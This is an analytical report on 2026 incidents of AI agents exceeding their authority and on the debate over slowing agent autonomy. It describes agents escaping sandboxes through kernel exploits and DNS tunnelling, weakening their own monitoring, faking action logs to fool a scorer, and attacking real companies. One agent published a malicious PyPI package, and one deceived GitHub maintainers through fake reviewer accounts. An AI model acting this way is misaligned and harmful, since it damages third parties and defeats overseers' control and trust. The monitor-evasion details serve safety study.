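Often only authorisation separates a useful discovery from an intrusion. On June 26, for example, OpenAI's agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which OpenAI later reported to the developer. If OpenAI had asked the agents to test Artifactory, the discovery would have supported the case for using agents widely.

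One answer is that most of the gains don't require the access that caused the accidents. An agent can read source code, test a copy in isolation and give a proposed repair to a person without having access to a live database. The case for this kind of use is therefore much stronger than the case for letting agents run live systems, and most of the figures above support only the more limited use.

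Isolation reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, as the escape of OpenAI's ExploitGym agents showed. An agent that is good at finding flaws is also more likely to find one in its own sandbox. The agents on July 19 escaped their sandbox with a Linux kernel exploit, and OpenAI's October run produced hundreds of exploits of that kind.

### Restricting access by user and purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they can control who uses these abilities and for what. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the skills that help a security team also help an attacker, so Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Approved organisations can apply for one of three levels of access.

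Defense Access covers work such as investigating an attack or analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test, but individual researchers cannot apply for it. Specialized Access is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together.

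Anthropic tested these restrictions with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, trying each one five times. Without approved access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

This is good evidence that the filters treat customers differently according to their level of access, but weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker, who might disguise an attack as ordinary programming or steal an approved customer's login. Login theft is a realistic danger. In late October someone put a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, and up to 5,000 users installed it in about eleven hours. Hackaday reports that it gave the attacker a way into affected machines.

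Anthropic also monitors approved customers for misuse, which normally requires it to keep their data. But for now, some organisations that it has allowed to use its strongest models without data retention can use the programme without it too. If one of them misuses the model, Anthropic presumably has less data to examine.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's first attempts to investigate the July intrusion failed because commercial models refused to help. Defense Access now covers that kind of work, but Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days and the attack was over in a weekend, so a company would have to apply before it needed help.

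Both companies have been widening access. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and now accepts applications from many more security teams. OpenAI argued in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) for reaching more defenders through the security firms they already use. Only the firms have direct access to the model, not their customers, so OpenAI has fewer organisations to vet. DARPA took a more open approach with its competition, announcing in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the teams' systems would be available as open source, which lets both small projects and attackers use them.

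In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. The October test suggests that Anthropic's filters have become useful, but we would learn much more from a record of how approved customers behave.

Even perfect vetting would not stop agents from exceeding their instructions. In July, OpenAI was running a legitimate test of its own models, and any approval process based on user and purpose would have allowed it.

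## The case for slowing the growth of agent autonomy

In July, OpenAI's developers lost track of agents they had built. The argument for slowing down is that developers have shown they cannot reliably contain their most capable agents or notice what those agents are doing. Agents should therefore gain autonomy, meaning the freedom to work longer and reach more systems before a person checks on them, no faster than developers can prove that containment works.

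Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, voiced this worry at a Hindustan Times conference in November 2026. He said that serious losses of control were already happening, so far only in cyberspace, and could easily happen in financial markets too. He also asked when someone should have known that OpenAI's agents had got out. A United Nations scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July intrusion fits that description because OpenAI neither constrained the agents nor stopped them during the intrusion.

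### What the calls for a slowdown ask for

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), describes a stronger request than the one they made. OpenAI supported the idea but expects the need for a slower pace to arise "at some point in the future", according to its statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz).

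Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should already be improving their models more slowly. One reason is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is the July intrusion. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

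Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He would let training continue, but he wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

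In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on AI that builds AI. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the standard Anthropic wants others to match is "woefully inadequate".

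The leaders of Finland and Norway want governments to bar AI systems from the market if they fail safety and control tests. Such a ban would not have prevented the July intrusion, because the research model behind most of it was not meant for release.

### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company soon restored a limited way of running code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for customers while it strengthened its sandboxes, tried to break out of them and extended its monitoring.

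OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place. At the start of September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra, an upcoming model with unusually strong hacking skills, until the right safeguards were ready. Astra had played no part in the July intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown. On September 1, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

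In the August post, OpenAI also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. Under the new system, automatic detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an agent appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That is a substantial amount, and some evidence that the company took the problem seriously.

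### The escape of September 20

About a month later, an agent in a training run got round the new restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The agent had to identify a fact about a person from clues in a blog post, and was supposed to have access only to a stored, offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it guessed that the question came from a public test called BrowseComp, downloaded the test's questions from the stored copy and searched them for the answer.

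That failed as well, so the agent tried to contact a public chatbot. The sandbox blocked the direct request, but the agent found that the sandbox's DNS server, which translates website names into numeric addresses, could still reach the internet. The agent hid a question about the capital of France inside a request for an address, and it received the chatbot's answer after allowing more time for a reply. It then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a wider connection.

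A human reviewer acknowledged an alert about the agent, but the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI says its scoring had already penalised this behaviour correctly. If so, penalties alone were not enough to prevent it, and faulty rewards are a less complete explanation than they seemed.

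OpenAI abandoned that model. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that work resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That count seems to start on September 20, when OpenAI stopped the single run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to stop the rest to September 25, so the wider pause probably lasted about six days.

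During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape. They found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and concluded that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed.

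Outside checks were less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on October 22.

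### A cancelled release and Anthropic's pause

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says the company dropped the plan in September because the model had reportedly been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the reason was that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Both explanations may be true. Engadget describes the launch as cancelled, but within weeks OpenAI had resumed most of the training it had paused.

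On September 1 OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and by the end of the month it had shelved Astra's successor. Giving up a flagship product in a competitive market is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause of a few days. It also shows that good results from one model guarantee little about the next.

Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. Earlier that month, the company had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These positions are compatible because a developer can stop some kinds of training without stopping all work on a model.

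### What a safety case would have to show

OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a safety case before frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. The July and September agents did their damage before deployment, so a safety case prepared only for release would have come too late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

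The safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. A reviewer did see an alert, but detection did little good while the agent carried on for hours. Writing the assumptions down still had some value, because once the agent had disproved one of them, OpenAI had a clear reason to stop its other runs too.

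A convincing case for agents like these would need evidence that containment holds when agents at least as skilled as the ones in training attack it and have plenty of time to look for gaps. The case would also have to cover groups, because showing that one agent can't leave its sandbox is weak evidence that a thousand agents sharing a server can be contained. In OpenAI's tests before the October restart, agents still found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

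Monitoring has to cover everything the agents start, and the agents must not be able to turn it off. After two of its agents weakened monitoring in early October, OpenAI said it would require a monitoring safety case for every category of work and automatically end any work that fell short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The developer would also have to show that someone will act on an alarm, which is harder to establish in advance. Realistic drills, unlike a better sandbox, might have changed the responders' decision in June to let the run continue.

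Evidence about the agents' own behaviour would also help. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging for the situation that went wrong in July. But OpenAI designed the test after July around a known kind of failure, so a model that passes it might still exceed its authority in an unfamiliar way.

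The hardest question is how much evidence of safety to require. Nobody can prove that an agent will never escape, so requiring certainty would amount to a permanent stop, which Amodei rejects. But if a developer only had to convince itself, the September run would have passed. This is a good reason to have outside evaluators examine the developer's case, provided they can also test the repairs.

### The arguments against slowing down

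Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports him to some extent, since it also happened without an industry-wide agreement. But holding back a release doesn't stop agents from causing harm inside the developer's own network or escaping from it. Elon Musk suggested that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, which has the same problem.

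Companies may also be unwilling to slow down for long on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from cooperating but fears that the other will take advantage. OpenAI has paused alone for weeks, but that doesn't show that a company could do so for the year or two that Amodei has in mind.

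A longer slowdown would therefore probably need governments, and the US government has refused to slow down. President Trump said after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. But he agreed with Xi to share information about AI dangers, and a few days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

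Organisations that use agents can limit autonomy without waiting for an international agreement. The Hindustan Times cites reports that several US banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. India's central bank has proposed that the firms it regulates classify models partly by their autonomy and keep the ability to shut them down.

The most serious objection to slowing down is that it also delays the security benefits of agents. If only careful developers slow down, attackers could get agents elsewhere while defenders are still waiting. Safeguards can also hold back defenders, even without a pause. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities.

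The strength of this objection depends on what slows down. A year without better models could leave many flaws undiscovered. Limits on what agents may do unsupervised would hinder defenders much less, since most of the security gains so far don't depend on access to live systems. Testing containment also improves security. While trying to break out in September, OpenAI's agents found that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, could let an attacker run code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, and released updated versions after OpenAI told them.

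## Did the agents know they were exceeding their task?

Clearer instructions help only if the agent didn't know where its task ended. If it mistook a real company for a fictional one, the developer can list the machines that belong to the task. If it knew the company was off limits and attacked it anyway, repeating the limit won't be enough, and the developer has to change the agent's training or block its access to the company's machines.

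In this section, an agent knows that an action is out of scope if, by the time it acts, it has registered the limit from its instructions or from what it sees. This definition doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs as people do.

### Reasoning, behaviour and confessions

The strongest evidence is what an agent writes in its chain of thought before it acts. If it writes that its user has authorised one server and then attacks a different one, it had registered the limit before it attacked. But a model can also act on something it never writes down. OpenAI concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

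Behaviour is the next best evidence. An agent that invents an identity presumably expects someone to object to its real one. But in a hacking exercise, fooling a fictional employee may be part of the task, so an invented identity can have an innocent explanation.

An explanation that someone requests afterwards is much weaker evidence of what the agent knew. The model can often recount its commands accurately because it still has the record of the session. But it makes up its reasons when asked, and a plausible reason may not be the one that led to the command. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught every model it tested trying to cheat at least some of the time in hacking tests. When the testers questioned them afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

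The PocketOS agent's "confession" may overstate what it knew. The agent said it had violated every principle, which sounds like a knowing breach, but it also said it had guessed wrongly about the test environment, which sounds like a mistake. Neither statement is good evidence of what led to the deletion. The agent's earlier search for a token is better evidence, because the agent had evidently registered that it lacked the access it needed, though this doesn't show it knew the command would reach live data.

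### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

The clearest record of agents knowingly exceeding their task comes from the attack on Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the test was meant to include hacking Hugging Face.

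They based this on AI analysts' scans of 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. The analysts tended to favor the agents they reviewed, so they are more likely to have missed admissions than to have exaggerated them.

The agents joined for mixed reasons. The AI analysts labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, but they consider loyalty to "peers" part of the explanation because agents freely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. It wrote "Sacrifice rational," reasoning that its own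 prospects might already be close to zero.

Some agents also treated the message board as an authority. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was allowed to see what they gave access to, because nothing on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face. Posts on the board could not authorise this. Training to collaborate may have led the agents to treat requests on the board as instructions. That could explain why an agent followed another's orders, but not why it continued after writing that the user had not authorised the attack.

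The agents could respect a limit they treated as binding, but their scruples rarely changed what they did. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another held a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it that way, although it continued with the rest of the attack. A third found email credentials on the hijacked Modal application and asked the board whether it could write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent complied.

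The few agents that considered alerting a human gave reasons for not doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not part of its task. Another noted that there was no user to tell and did not look for another way to report what it had seen.

The agents' attempts at concealment also show that they expected the scorer to reject what they had done. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. At least 96 faked some entries, mostly in small experiments where the record showed one command while another had run. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. The agents did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read them. Their chains of thought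 are more credible as a result, since the agents had little reason to shape them for an audience.

### Real companies in fictional exercises

OpenAI had told its agents what they could attack, but in a different set of tests, Anthropic unintentionally gave its agents false information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises built by the contractor Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a flag. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

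In the first incident, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

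In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that the developers would install it, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a number, and when they failed, it found an email provider that did not ask for one.

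Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake because it did not recognise the issuers of the websites' genuine security certificates and because the systems gave the year, correctly, as 2026.

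In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. For most of the run, it treated the machines it reached as part of the exercise. It later found that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, finds it encouraging that the more advanced models behaved better. Anthropic suggests the same but warns against drawing firm conclusions. The warning is sound because each model faced a different scenario, and the evidence that a target was real may have been clearer in some scenarios than in others.

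Models from other companies had similar problems in Irregular's tests. In a case that OpenAI (2026) disclosed, the testers had told its models that they had no internet access, and a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. The model exploited the site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation, and used credentials it found to operate the site. Google says Gemini stopped its three intrusions when it realised that the companies were real. If so, ignorance is a good explanation for its earlier steps. Irregular's tests also led to a case involving a Meta model, but without a record of the agent's instructions and reasoning, it is unclear whether the agent knew it was exceeding its task.

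Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four arose in tests built by the same contractor, and describes them as a problem with outside testing rather than four separate model failures. The shared contractor explains well how the agents reached real systems, but explains less about what they did after noticing that the systems were real.

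### Second thoughts about Mythos 5

At first Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September it changed its assessment of the PyPI case. Anthropic now says Mythos 5 had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and acted consistently with knowing this, although the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation.

In an experiment, Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have stopped it. The experiment does not show that the model would attack if it were certain the company was real, but it is better evidence than another reading of the original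 transcript.

This case qualifies the ranking of evidence. If an agent writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it, the statement is strong evidence that it knew it was exceeding its task. But a claim that everything is fictional may be either sincere or a convenient reason to continue, so the agent's behaviour deserves more weight than the claim.

Such statements can also mislead a monitor. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. A reviewer that sees the excuse alongside the action seems inclined to accept it.

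### A fake reviewer on GitHub

AISI's own test in July 2026 involved real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. They could use the internet to download tools, but AISI did not tell them what else they could or could not do online. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had violated internet-access rules. An agent can't knowingly break a rule it hasn't been told, but the list of permitted networks should have made it cautious about outside systems.

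In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise. It found a real project that it apparently took to be part of the task, and proposed adding malicious code to it. It then researched the project's maintainers, emailed them under invented names, and wrote hidden instructions for any AI coding tool that might read them in a bug report.

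When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then planned to have a second account endorse the code a few minutes later so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for its "independent verification". The maintainer still refused the change.

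The agent's reasoning clearly shows that it meant to deceive. It is less clear whether the agent knew it was deceiving a real person, because it would have had to deceive a simulated maintainer too. AISI describes the evidence on this as mixed.

AISI cannot blame the behaviour entirely on an impossible task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but in others it had the instructions it needed and still went outside the simulated networks.

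GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside services, and briefly exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI says the model was looking for a way into the simulated network and that these actions were not necessary for the task. The server did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

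### Astra's simulated attacks

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation so that an attack could not reach real people. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

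Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without a human's approval. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but OpenAI's own system card reports the evaluations Socket describes. Asking for permission is good evidence that the agent recognized that it might lack authority before it continued.

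These results cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. They also differ from OpenAI's own ExploitGym results, in which Sol often attacked the surrounding infrastructure and Astra never did. Part of the difference may be because AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Astra is the more skilled hacker, so Sol may have started attacks that it couldn't finish. Even so, Astra completed such an attack in more than a quarter of runs, so it does not reliably stay within its task.

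Astra may also have recognised that the targets were simulated. If so, the figures overstate how often it would attack real maintainers under the same conditions. They would still show how often it goes outside its assigned targets when it believes nobody will be hurt. The PyPI case shows that such a belief can be wrong.

### Does believing in a simulation excuse the attack?

A false belief can excuse someone for exceeding their authority. If a client hires a security tester to break into an office and gives the wrong address, the client is largely to blame for the break-in. Opus 4.7's first moves against the real company were much like this, because Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access and asked it to attack a company with the same name. Evaluators also deliberately make their fictional targets look real, so a realistic website did not prove that anything had gone wrong.

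The excuse gets weaker as evidence accumulates. A tester who finds that a system may belong to another firm should call the client before going further. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 worked out that publishing its package would be an attack if the internet was real, but decided on weak grounds that it wasn't and never reconsidered them. Stopping would have lost Anthropic one test run, while its mistake exposed 15 real systems to malware. When the possible harms are this unequal, an agent should stop or ask while it is still unsure.

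An agent that believes it is in a simulation still has to ask whether the exercise allows its next action. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, but the test did not include other companies' servers.

Accepting the excuse would also make agents easy to misuse, because anyone who wanted to attack a real company could tell an agent that the company was fictional.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That is plausible for the first steps of Anthropic's incidents, when the models had little reason to doubt what they had read. But OpenAI's agents had a clear limit, discussed it at length and worked around it. McKerchar therefore advises anyone who points an agent at their own systems to assume it can reach the whole internet, including their suppliers, until they have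 shown that their containment prevents this.

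## Does the behaviour appear in everyday use with safeguards on?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's production safeguards, so OpenAI considers the tests a poor guide to how its products behave. Critics reply that agents have also exceeded their authority on everyday jobs such as looking up government statistics. Both claims can be true, because developers often train and test agents on everyday jobs with the safeguards off.

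### OpenAI's comparison

After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. OpenAI ran the test with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models, and again with the harness and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product. With the Codex setup, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the generic instructions. Elsewhere in its technical report, OpenAI attributes a fall of more than a hundredfold to the ChatGPT harness and instructions, so it is unclear whether it tested one product or both.

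The remaining 1% is a share of the original rate, not of all runs. OpenAI measured a rate of 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so a 99% fall would leave about one attack in 180 attempts.

OpenAI also tried its auto-review system on some of the runs from the Hugging Face attack. In Codex, auto-review has a second model check any command that needs extra permissions, then blocks a risky command or asks the user to confirm it. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Because an attack takes many steps, these flags would give many chances to stop it, provided someone acts on them.

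OpenAI's customer filters would also have flagged the agents' hacking. But those filters screen for dangerous hacking requests, and a request for hospital statistics doesn't look like one.

OpenAI calls the harness and auto-review results preliminary and doesn't say how many runs they rest on. Nobody outside the company has repeated the tests, and Wijk and colleagues could not have repeated them on the research model because they had no permission to run it. Both tests also concern ExploitGym, where OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong. The results are fairly good evidence that the safeguards would have made the July attack much less likely, but they provide little evidence about agents doing other tasks, such as repairing a server or searching for a statistic.

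The comparison also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it is unclear which made the difference. The agents in July already had a clear instruction to use only the specified vulnerability, and many ignored it. If standing instructions to stay within bounds work better than that one did, it would be useful to know why.

Many customers also run agents with fewer safeguards than those in the comparison. Codex's instructions apply only in Codex, and OpenAI recommends auto-review mode, but not every customer uses it. The PocketOS agent ran in another company's harness, and many Claude Code users have approved nearly all commands in advance.

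Mowshowitz welcomes extra safeguards as a second line of defence, but argues that a model is still fundamentally misaligned if it will get round its restrictions whenever it can. An agent that behaves well only under supervision may be good enough for a customer as long as the supervision works, but it is a more serious problem for developers, because they do much of the work of building a model before those safeguards are in place.

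### Internal use at OpenAI

The best-documented case outside hacking tests involves a general-purpose model that OpenAI staff were using inside the company. It was designed to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules call for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, got past the sandbox's block on outside access and posted its work publicly.

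The conflicting instructions partly excuse the model's choice of GitHub, but not its escape from the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the model spent an hour looking for a way out, whereas earlier models had given up on that part of the task. The harm was small. OpenAI lost control over when it published an idea, and other contestants benefited. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and a series of record-breaking entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

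Another case arose in a researcher's actual work. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* describes an internal OpenAI model that was constructing a formal mathematical proof on May 27, 2026. When it had difficulty, it proposed getting material from another team's work. The researcher told it to drop the idea and solve the problem locally. The model acknowledged the instruction, then returned to its plan and used a GitHub credential it found on the machine. The credential ended up in a public repository, and OpenAI disabled the keys. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour, but the researcher noticed it first.

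This is stronger evidence about everyday use than the GitHub submission, because a person was working with the agent and had just refused permission. But the model was unreleased and unusually persistent, so this is still not customer use.

Because of incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions rather than individual commands. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that he was surprised OpenAI had not had this kind of monitoring before, and that it should be standard.

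OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring its user's other live machines. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. An outsider might not call that minor, since only those machines' access controls kept the model out.

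OpenAI wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but the period was short and few people had access.

### Ordinary questions and government websites

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* that the agent reached restricted health-spending data as well as public data. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on September 10, and said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly rebuked the company, which apologised. Cross doesn't say whether the agent was being trained, tested or used, or which safeguards were on.

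The setting of the American cases is clearer. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing its agents' internet access "during training and evaluation". Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then involved routine research, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). The agents consulted government websites as authoritative sources.

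The agents read public information on two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and OpenAI found no break-in. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that agents also obtained Census Bureau data with developer credentials they had found online. The data was public, but nobody had authorised the agents to use those credentials.

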